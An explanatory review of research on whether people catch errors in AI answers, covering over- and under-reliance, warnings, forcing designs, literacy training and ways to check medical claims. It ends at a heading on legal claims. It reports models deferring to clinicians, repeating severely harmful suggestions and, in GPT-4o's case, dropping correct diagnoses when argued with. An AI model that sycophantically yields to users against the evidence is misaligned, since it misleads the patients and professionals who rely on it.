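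A small experiment with AI agents, which carry out whole tasks for a user, suggests that people can quickly become less alert to errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested whether people would notice defects in an agent's work that gave no obvious sign. Participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. Participants often felt very confident after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's results did not correct this. The numbers are too small to be conclusive, but if the effect is real it matters, because an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time will often give a long run of good answers before a bad one.

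There is also evidence that people rely too little on accurate systems. *Transparent systems, opaque results* concludes from earlier research that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found something similar with generative AI in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 people an AI tool that got one, three or five of ten diagrams wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. If they expected the same error rates to continue, the chance was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, but their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Bids were lower when the tool had made more errors, but participants undervalued the most accurate tool most. Some of this caution may reflect doubts about their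 own ability, because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves.

These participants saw every error the tool made. Ruth would not have known that "three months" was wrong if her brother hadn't gone to the airport. People can't lower their trust because of errors they never learn about. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that nobody has tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the AI's advice is usually right.

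### What people do outside experiments

Evidence about everyday use is thinner. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI in their jobs. Workers with more confidence in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Many said their thinking had shifted from producing material to verifying it and fitting it into their work.

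The survey can't show that confidence in AI makes people careless, because people may feel confident about an AI on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway. It also relies on people's memories of their own thinking, and someone who accepted a false answer without noticing can't report it. The researchers also didn't measure whether the finished work was right.

Many people say they check what AI systems tell them, but they may do so less often than they say. The Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a source link in Google's AI summary on about 1 per cent of visits to results pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent when no summary appeared. Many of these searches probably didn't matter enough to check, and some people may have checked in other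 ways. But the figures suggest that source links protect few readers from wrong answers, because few readers open them.

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students said they had stopped evaluating the code and information that AI produced. When they got stuck, some turned to the AI again instead of trying to understand the problem themselves. One student used it for parts of a project that were new to them. It "started changing a ton of things at once", and the student could no longer tell whether it was on the right track. These accounts show how reliance can deepen, but they don't measure how common this is.

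The survey of knowledge workers and the browsing data don't record how often the AI was wrong, so they can't show how often people accept wrong answers in ordinary use. Chat logs would help only partly, because researchers could check the AI's answers but could seldom tell what the user believed before asking.

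## Can people learn to recognise made-up answers?

People could be taught either of two skills for spotting false answers. One is noticing that a particular answer is false, as Ruth's brother would have done if he had remembered the six-month rule. The other is knowing which kinds of claim are often wrong, so that Ruth looks up any exact period of validity, even one that sounds right. The first skill requires some knowledge of the subject, because plausibility monitoring compares a claim with what the reader already knows. The second requires much less, so people could in principle learn it once and apply it to any subject.

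Even people who are looking for false claims often miss them. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites research in which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with only 55 per cent accuracy, and 44 per cent on complex clinical material. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) measured people's brain activity while they looked for hallucinated content. Merely seeing such content did not produce the brain's usual response to anomalies.

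People also have to act on their doubts about an answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes being sceptical of an answer from checking it and from relying on it. It describes an experiment with 77 people in which those who relied most on the AI sometimes hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway.

### Which kinds of claim are risky?

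Some kinds of claim, such as quotations, are easy to get wrong, and the mistakes are hard to spot, whoever makes them. A best man who quotes Churchill in a wedding speech may well get the words wrong or quote something that someone else said.

| Kind of claim | Example | Why it is risky |
|---|---|---|
| Exact references and quotations | The page on which Clifford describes the shipowner | One wrong digit or word makes it false |
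| Numbers with units or dates | A castle's walls are 3.4 metres thick | A wrong figure looks just like the right one |
| Obscure people and places | The birthday of a village's first mayor | Few texts give the fact, and few readers know it |
| Recent changes | A visa fee that rose last month | Most pages still give the old fee |
| Answers to questions with a false premise | Why a country abolished a tax it never had | The question asks for an explanation, so the answer supplies one |

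HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* reports a test in which researchers wrote 300 medical queries, each with one fabricated detail. One chatbot described the non-existent Casper-Lew Syndrome as a rare neurological condition that causes fever, neck stiffness and headaches. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt greatly reduced such answers. Someone who isn't sure whether a disease or a tax exists can therefore ask first whether it does.

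Queen and Zou found that invented references have clearly become rarer, so the bigger worry now is a real reference that doesn't support the claim. Web search should also have reduced errors about recent changes, although it can still return an old page. Artificial Analysis' results show that obscure facts remain a problem even for the most accurate models. There is less evidence about whether false quotations and false premises have become rarer.

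It seems sensible to check the risky kinds of claim first, but researchers have hardly tested whether people who know which kinds are risky catch more errors. Blanchard and colleagues found no experiment that compared how closely people examine different kinds of claim. The nearest evidence, which they summarise, is a 2023 experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. People who read a description of where a particular AI tended to fail became better at finding its errors in three fields.

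### Marking up a paragraph

Suppose Ruth is going to London and an AI system tells her the following, in which two of the five claims are invented:

> The Rosetta Stone is in the British Museum. French soldiers found it in Egypt in 1799. It weighs 1,240 kilograms. Part of its text praises a king for cutting taxes. Champollion called it "a door with three keys".

A trained reader would mark each claim before looking anything up.

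| Claim | Her mark | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| It is in the British Museum | Well known, no need to check | Not checked (true) |
| French soldiers found it in 1799 | Exact date, look up | True |
| It weighs 1,240 kilograms | Number with a unit, look up | False: it weighs about 760 |
| The text praises a king for cutting taxes | Sounds odd, but she can't judge, look up | True |
| Champollion called it "a door with three keys" | Exact quotation, look up | No source for it |

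If Ruth had gone by what sounded wrong, she would probably have picked the claim about taxes, which is true. The false weight sounds fine because hardly anyone knows what the stone weighs. She could settle only the first claim without looking anything up. Failing to find the quotation is a good reason not to repeat it, but it doesn't prove that Champollion, who deciphered the hieroglyphs, never said it. If she only wants to know which museum to visit, she can leave the other four claims unchecked.

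### What users say they notice

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a survey published in December 2025, asked people about their experiences with ChatGPT. Of those who used such systems, 68 per cent said they had come across hallucinations, 18 per cent said they had not, and 14 per cent weren't sure. Among those who had come across them, 58 per cent said they noticed the errors because the content was poor. Another 5 per cent mentioned intuition or common sense.

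These answers are weak evidence of how well people detect errors, because respondents can describe only the errors they caught. One respondent had noticed no hallucinations but said they couldn't rule out having been affected. Some respondents also contradicted themselves, saying that they always verified the AI's output and then that they relied on its summaries uncritically.

More careful questionnaires have the same weakness. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) developed ten questions about how reliable an AI's answers seem and tried them on 193 people. They stress that the scale measures perceived reliability and that nobody has yet compared its scores with how often the answers were wrong. People who know more about AI may not be better judges of themselves. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger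 Trap in Reverse*, AI-literate users of ChatGPT overestimated their own performance more than novices did.

### Better judgement or general distrust?

A remedy can reduce the number of wrong answers people accept either by improving their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, or by making them distrust everything. Suppose Ruth sees 100 AI answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and has to accept or reject each one.

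| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80 |
| After training that makes her distrustful | 48 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 62 |
| After training that improves her discrimination | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 86 |

Both kinds of training halve the number of wrong answers Ruth accepts, so counting only those would show no difference between them. But if training makes her distrustful, she also rejects 24 more right answers and does worse overall. A simple measure of discrimination is the share of right answers she accepts minus the share of wrong answers she accepts. It is 30 percentage points before training (90 minus 60), still 30 after she becomes distrustful (60 minus 30), and 60 after her discrimination improves (90 minus 30).

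Distrust does less harm outside experiments, where Ruth can look up an answer she doubts instead of rejecting it. This takes time, but if she does it, she can keep the answer when it is good.

### Warnings and disclaimers

Many chatbots display a warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this one on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read an argument for the other diagnosis, presented as ChatGPT's. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time with the warning and 15.3 per cent without it. They ignored most of the advice even without the warning, so it could do little to make them more distrustful. Because either diagnosis was defensible, the trial couldn't test whether the warning helped students tell correct advice from incorrect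 advice.

People may also stop noticing a warning that is always there. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated how much a disclaimer had influenced them. For AI-generated information, the average rating was 3.11 with a disclaimer banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer. One respondent reported trusting the information more because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

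Stronger warnings can make people trust AI less without helping them tell true claims from false ones. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Spearing and colleagues, who told people in advance that AI was an unreliable source. The warning lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of the false claims they then read.

*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) had better results on a question-answering task. The table shows the percentage of questions that participants answered correctly.

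| | No hallucinations | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100 | 64 | 56 |
| Standard warning | 97 | 81 | 69 |

People who saw the standard warning scored 3 percentage points lower when the AI made no errors and 13 to 17 points higher when it did, so the warning seems to have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Warnings tailored to the answer worked even better, especially when the AI hallucinated a lot, and the people who saw them trusted the AI more than the other groups did. But a specific warning can direct readers to the doubtful parts of an answer only if the software can identify them. These gains came while people could see the warnings, so they don't show that anyone learned to find errors unaided.

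### Uncertainty and highlighting

An AI system can also express doubt in its answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research in which wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to over-rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the phrasing. Such wording helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the system hedges its wrong answers more than its right ones. If it hedged everything, people would just trust it less.

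Highlighting the words a model is unsure about shows readers what to check, but in a 2025 trial, this and two other remedies mainly produced distrust. The trial, by Bo and colleagues and reported by Blanchard and colleagues, asked 400 people to solve logic problems from a law-school admission test and estimate quantities from images. It compared highlighting with a permanent disclaimer and with advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each remedy reduced over-reliance in at least some versions, but generally none improved appropriate reliance. In some groups, people even became more confident after deciding badly.

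Explanations can have the opposite fault and make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reports a 2026 experiment that compared several kinds of explanation. People who saw the AI's reasoning accepted 75 per cent of its right answers, the highest share of any group. But only one format, labelled E+/−, led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than they did when they saw the solution alone. Judging by its label, this format gives reasons both for and against the answer.

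*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Ruth could easily check an explanation that points to a line on the ministry's page, but working through a long argument might take her as much effort as finding the answer herself.

### Answering first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. Zana Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in 2021, in an experiment on nutrition decisions. Forcing designs, such as making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, reduced over-reliance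 more than explanations did. The designs that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating.

The technique doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The designs especially failed with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, even though they should help such people. Answering first also helps more when people know enough to have an answer. The quiz players who were hard to mislead knew their subject, but Ruth would only have been guessing whether the answer was three months or six.

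*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reports a trial of whether the benefit lasts. Researchers randomly assigned 552 US adults to practise on ten health claims in one of three ways. One group saw an AI's verdict straight away, a second had to judge the evidence before seeing the verdict, and a third practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of the participants judged 16 new claims with evidence but no AI.

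The trial found no evidence that judging first gave people a lasting advantage over seeing the verdict straight away. Those who had judged first had about 21 per cent lower odds of a right answer, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), so it is unclear whether judging first put them at a disadvantage. The AI's verdicts were also always correct, so nobody practised rejecting a wrong one, and the trial didn't test whether people can learn to catch false answers.

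### Practice with feedback

Unlike a warning or a forcing design alone, feedback shows people which of their judgements were wrong. Shaw and Nave found that combining feedback with rewards improved people's ability to tell correct AI answers from wrong ones, but they didn't test whether the improvement lasted.

Correcting people's beliefs may not teach them to judge new claims. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed news items with an AI system in three sessions over four weeks. The conversations helped them judge those items. But at the start of the last session, before they used the AI, their accuracy was 6.8 percentage points lower than at the start of the first. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so their accuracy may not have changed, but a large improvement is unlikely. Only 67 of the 105 recruits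 finished, and the study had no comparison group without AI.

According to Trattner, a better test would have people who had practised with AI judge new claims after a delay and without AI. Researchers would compare their accuracy with that of people who had practised without AI and people who hadn't practised. If accuracy were 70 per cent after practice with AI, 70 per cent after practice without it, and 60 per cent after no practice, practising with AI would have taught people something, but no more than practising without it.

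In daily life, people rarely find out whether an AI answer was true unless something goes wrong. Ruth could test herself by guessing whether each claim is true before she looks it up, and keeping score. If she did no better than chance on dates and weights, she would at least know not to trust her guesses about them.

### AI literacy courses

Courses in AI literacy explain how AI systems work and where they fail. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes a small trial with 36 Estonian school students. They were randomly assigned to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limitations and how to use it well. The students then worked on eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong on half of them.

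| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
| AI literacy text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |

The text did not significantly reduce how often students accepted wrong advice, but it did make them reject correct advice more often. If anything, they became worse at telling the two apart. Similarly, students who took more time over wrong advice were less likely to accept it, but those who took more time over correct advice were more likely to reject it. The sample is too small to be conclusive, and Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake.

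A longer course with practical exercises had more promising results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils aged about 13 to 15 who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. Two days after the workshop, all of them solved science problems with a chatbot. For each problem they received a suggested prompt, which sometimes left out important information.

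The workshop group accepted 51.5 per cent of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent in the other group. The difference was smaller for complete prompts, at 74.4 per cent against 79.2 per cent. When the workshop group accepted an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent in the other group. Their final scores were slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

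This looks more like discrimination than distrust, but the evidence is weak. Pupils scored higher after the workshop on a standard measure of how well they told complete prompts from incomplete ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The school assigned whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The workshop didn't teach pupils to check facts against outside sources. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' descriptions of their own attitudes and habits did not predict their scores, which is another reason to test what people do instead of asking them.

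Longer training doesn't guarantee protection either, since NEJM Clinician reports that planted errors still misled physicians who had completed a 20-hour course.

### Lateral reading

Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it. *Althea* (2026) summarises research in which professional fact-checkers did this instead of studying the page closely, and substantially outperformed novices. A teaching method called SIFT turns lateral reading into four steps: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context.

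Suppose Ruth asks an AI system about visas, and it links to an official-looking website with a flag at the top. Studying the design and wording wouldn't reveal a good imitation. If she searches for the site's name instead, she may find within a minute that it belongs to a private agency that charges for forms that are otherwise free. She can then go to the ministry's own page. If the answer has no link, she can start by searching for the claim.

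Looking a claim up on other web pages should help a reader tell true claims from false ones, because what she finds can confirm a claim as well as disprove it. She also doesn't need to notice anything wrong first. It works less well if the other pages copied the same mistake, or if she reads only the AI summary above the search results, which may repeat it.

Much of the research on lateral reading concerns websites, so it is less certain that the technique helps people check AI answers. *Althea* notes that teaching information literacy improves how people evaluate sources, but that the effects fade without reinforcement. People therefore probably need to keep practising on the questions they actually ask.

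## How can medical claims be checked?

Medicine has unusually good sources for checking what an AI system says. Drug regulators approve a label for each licensed medicine, specialist societies publish guidelines, and researchers report their trials in journals. Many medical AI tools now search these sources and display the passages they used. A doctor can then check an answer without leaving the page, provided she can tell whether a passage supports the answer or is only about the same disease.

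### When the AI cites its sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors use the passages an AI tool cites. They built a tool called CORA, which searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook and wrote its answers with Llama-4 Scout, an openly downloadable model weaker than the leading ones. Forty-six doctors who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage had enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

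The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Thirty-seven doctors improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from the doctors reconsidering their answers, and a search engine might have helped as much.

The table shows what happened when CORA disagreed with a doctor and one of them was right.

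| | Doctor judged at least one passage supportive | Doctor judged none supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right: doctor adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors who thought a passage supported CORA's answer were much more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. The figures for wrong answers are imprecise because they come from only 23 and 25 decisions, but the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The researchers didn't assign supportive passages at random. Doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already doubted their own answer may have read the passages more generously. The experiment therefore can't show that the citations caused doctors to give up right answers.

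The study gives an idea of how well this kind of check works. Three doctors rated the passages for each of 192 questions. A majority judged that the passages supported CORA's answer on about 154 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of those. It was right on 65.8 per cent of the other 38. These figures imply that CORA got 24 questions wrong and that 11 of those answers (46 per cent) passed the check because the passages seemed to support them.

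Chanda and colleagues say a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the evidence needed for a correct answer. The doctors saw only the passages CORA had selected, without the name of the guideline or textbook, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. Outside the study, a doctor can open the whole guideline and check whether another paragraph contradicts the answer.

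### When doctors receive wrong advice

CORA made its errors on its own, but other researchers plant errors in AI advice so that they can compare doctors who see the errors with doctors who don't. In a 2025 trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, six written cases were diagnosed by 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. The doctors could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and for a randomly chosen half of them, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

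Doctors who saw AI recommendations with errors added in half of the cases averaged 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who saw the unaltered recommendations. Because the other half contained no added errors, the gap on the altered cases was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have done alone.

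An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

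Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported a more reassuring result in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs, and wrong AI advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy. However, the task was hard. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so there were few right answers for wrong advice to change. The researchers also varied whether doctors saw the AI's suggestion and a written explanation before or after making their own diagnosis. When doctors saw them before, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy, but writing down a diagnosis first takes little effort and gives the doctor something to compare with the AI's suggestion.

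Warnings about particular cases may help too. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This may overstate the benefit in practice, because the researchers chose the errors themselves, and other models may spot such errors more easily than the mistakes that models tend to share.

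### What the answer leaves out

A doctor who checks every sentence of an AI's answer can still miss what the answer leaves out. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026), specialists rated the benefit and harm of 4,249 possible actions in 100 cases. The cases came from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The researchers then examined which of these actions AI systems recommended and which they omitted.

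For 20 language models and four medical search tools, following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, more than following even the worst system. The medical search tools made the fewest severe errors.

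These harms are potential, because nobody treated a patient on this advice. The scoring was also strict. An action often counted as missing if the answer only implied it, though a doctor would fill in many such gaps herself.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 doctors wrote treatment plans for these cases. Those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans, but many AI systems did better alone. These doctors often left out appropriate actions that the AI had suggested. Important steps can therefore be missing from the AI's answer or dropped from the doctor's plan. A doctor can catch the first kind of omission by listing the steps in the relevant guideline and looking for each one in the answer, and the second by going through the AI's suggestions and giving a reason for each one she rejects.

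### Asking without suggesting the answer

The way a doctor asks can also make the check unreliable. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, in 21 configurations, on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. The researchers then added a clinician's reasoning but told the model to do its own analysis.

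When the reasoning came from an expert and included the right diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of this gain was copying. When the clinician's list left out the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting repeated, at least once, 38 per cent of the clinician's suggestions that could cause severe harm and 26 per cent of those that could kill.

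An AI system's agreement with a doctor is not an independent check if she has already told it her diagnosis. She should give it the facts and keep her conclusion to herself until it has answered. Asking "This looks like migraine, so which painkiller should I use?" encourages the model to accept the diagnosis. She could instead ask a neutral question, such as "A 45-year-old has had a sudden, severe headache for two hours and has a stiff neck. What could cause this, and what should I rule out first?" A neutral question should still include all the relevant findings, especially any that don't fit her diagnosis.

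A clinician can share her view afterwards, since good clinical reasoning often helps. Lopez and colleagues found that adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered the right diagnoses that misleading input had removed. This worked in all three models they tested and kept the benefit of expert input, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

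Arguing with the model isn't a good test either. When a clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97 per cent of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning on did so only 6 to 7 per cent of the time, but it also changed a wrong diagnosis only about 27 per cent of the time when the clinician argued for the right one.

### Checking a dose, a diagnosis or a treatment's effect

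An AI answer about a patient often combines a diagnosis, a treatment and a dose. A doctor has to check them separately because each has a different primary source.

| Claim | What to open | What to compare | When to stop and refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dose | The current product label, or a national formulary if the label doesn't cover the use | Age, weight, illness, route, strength, single or daily dose, maximum, kidney and liver function, other medicines | The sources disagree or don't cover this patient |
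| A diagnosis | The current guideline for the symptom or suspected disease | The patient's findings against the criteria, findings that don't fit, dangerous alternatives | There is a warning sign, or the answer depends on a test that the doctor can't do |
| A treatment's effect | The trial report, and a systematic review if there is one | Population, comparison, outcome, size of the effect, date | The patient differs from the people in the trial in a way that could change the result |

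The medicine and numbers in this example of a dose check are invented, and nobody should use them for treatment. A doctor asks an AI system how much of a liquid antibiotic to give a child who weighs 20 kg. It replies that the dose is 30 mg per kg three times a day, which is 600 mg or 12 ml each time. She checks the label's section for the child's age and infection, which gives 30 mg per kg *per day*, divided into three equal doses, with a maximum of 750 mg a day. The liquid contains 50 mg per ml.

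20 kg × 30 mg/kg per day = 600 mg per day

600 mg ÷ 3 = 200 mg per dose

200 mg ÷ 50 mg/ml = 4 ml per dose

The AI treated the amount "per day" as the amount for each dose, so its dose was three times too high and its daily total of 1,800 mg was far above the maximum. Repeating the arithmetic would not have revealed the error, because 20 times 30 is 600. Finding the number 30 on the label would not have revealed it either.

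The doctor then works backwards from the strength of the liquid in the bottle. Three doses of 4 ml contain 600 mg, which is 30 mg per kg per day for this child. If the pharmacy has only a weaker liquid, with 25 mg per ml, each dose becomes 8 ml. If the child has kidney disease and the label says to reduce the dose without saying by how much, she stops and asks a pharmacist.

A diagnosis is harder to check because no document records what is wrong with a particular patient. A guideline lists only which findings make a disease more or less likely. The doctor should write down her own list of possibilities, ask the AI without hinting at an answer, and then look for findings that would be surprising if the AI were right. A sudden, severe headache fits both migraine and bleeding around the brain. More reading can't settle which it is, so the patient needs urgent assessment in hospital.

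Suppose an AI system says that a drug halves the risk of a heart attack, and cites a trial. In this invented trial, 2 in 100 people who took a placebo had a heart attack within five years, compared with 1 in 100 who took the drug. The claim is true, but 100 people would have to take the drug for five years to prevent one heart attack.

The doctor should also check who took part in the trial. If everyone had already had a heart attack, the result may not apply to a healthy 40-year-old. A comparison with a placebo doesn't show that the drug is better than the one she already prescribes. If the trial measured only cholesterol, it doesn't show that the drug prevents heart attacks. Finally, she should look for later trials, safety warnings and retractions.

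### What patients can check

Patients have less medical knowledge to check AI's answers with, and many ask AI before they see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32 per cent of US adults said they had used chatbots for health information in the past year.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations and asked what kind of care each situation called for, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever sources they would normally use at home.

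The models on their own named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 per cent of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent and less than 44.2 per cent of the time, respectively. People without the chatbots, who mostly used search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's, chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users and named a relevant condition more often.

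In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds or more of all conversations, but people often didn't include it in their final answer. The models suggested just over two conditions per conversation on average, and a third of these were right. People were poor at choosing between them.

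Small differences in wording also changed the advice people got. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that when two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to the emergency room.

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024. Newer models know more medicine but still have trouble judging urgency in recent tests. *CARE-Bench* cites an evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a version for consumers, underestimated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and overestimated that of 64.8 per cent of problems manageable at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such failure rates depend partly on how researchers set up the test.

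A system that asks the questions itself may avoid some of these problems. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a study in which Google's AMIE system took the medical histories of 98 real patients before their appointments, while clinicians watched. The clinicians never had to stop a conversation for safety, though they flagged one hallucination and clarified points in five cases. The sample is small enough that the true rate of safety stops could still be about 3 per cent. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health also have no clinician watching.

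Fluent explanations are a particular risk for patients. Xu and colleagues also asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. With a language model's explanation, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. People still gained overall because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images. By these figures, they would gain on average if it was right more than about 61 per cent of the time, but that would not help somebody whose melanoma it called harmless.

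Patients can check some things themselves:

- whether the name and strength on the packet match the answer
- whether the leaflet gives the same dose and warns against taking the medicine with another one they use
- whether a national health service's page lists the same warning signs
- whether they told the AI their age, other illnesses and medicines, and whether they are pregnant

People usually can't tell whether a diagnosis fits, because checking may require an examination or a test, and they may not know which symptom matters. They can at least word their questions neutrally. Some people in Bean and colleagues' experiment asked questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed the possible replies. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, all six models tested became markedly less accurate when simulated patients expressed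 a biased view of their illness.

Mistakes about urgency also differ greatly in the harm they can do. If an AI system wrongly sends somebody to a doctor, the patient usually loses some time and money, but if it wrongly tells somebody with chest pain to stay at home, the patient could die. A person with severe or sudden symptoms should therefore call a doctor or an ambulance whatever the AI says, without checking its answer first.

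Patients who see a doctor should bring their chatbot conversation with them. Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet. He replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with bromide poisoning, hallucinations and paranoia. His doctors couldn't see what the chatbot had told him, which made it harder to work out what had happened. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that patients tell the doctor what they have noticed, what they have learned and what is still uncertain, instead of announcing the AI's diagnosis. This makes it easier for the doctor to form her own view first.

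## How can legal claims be checked?

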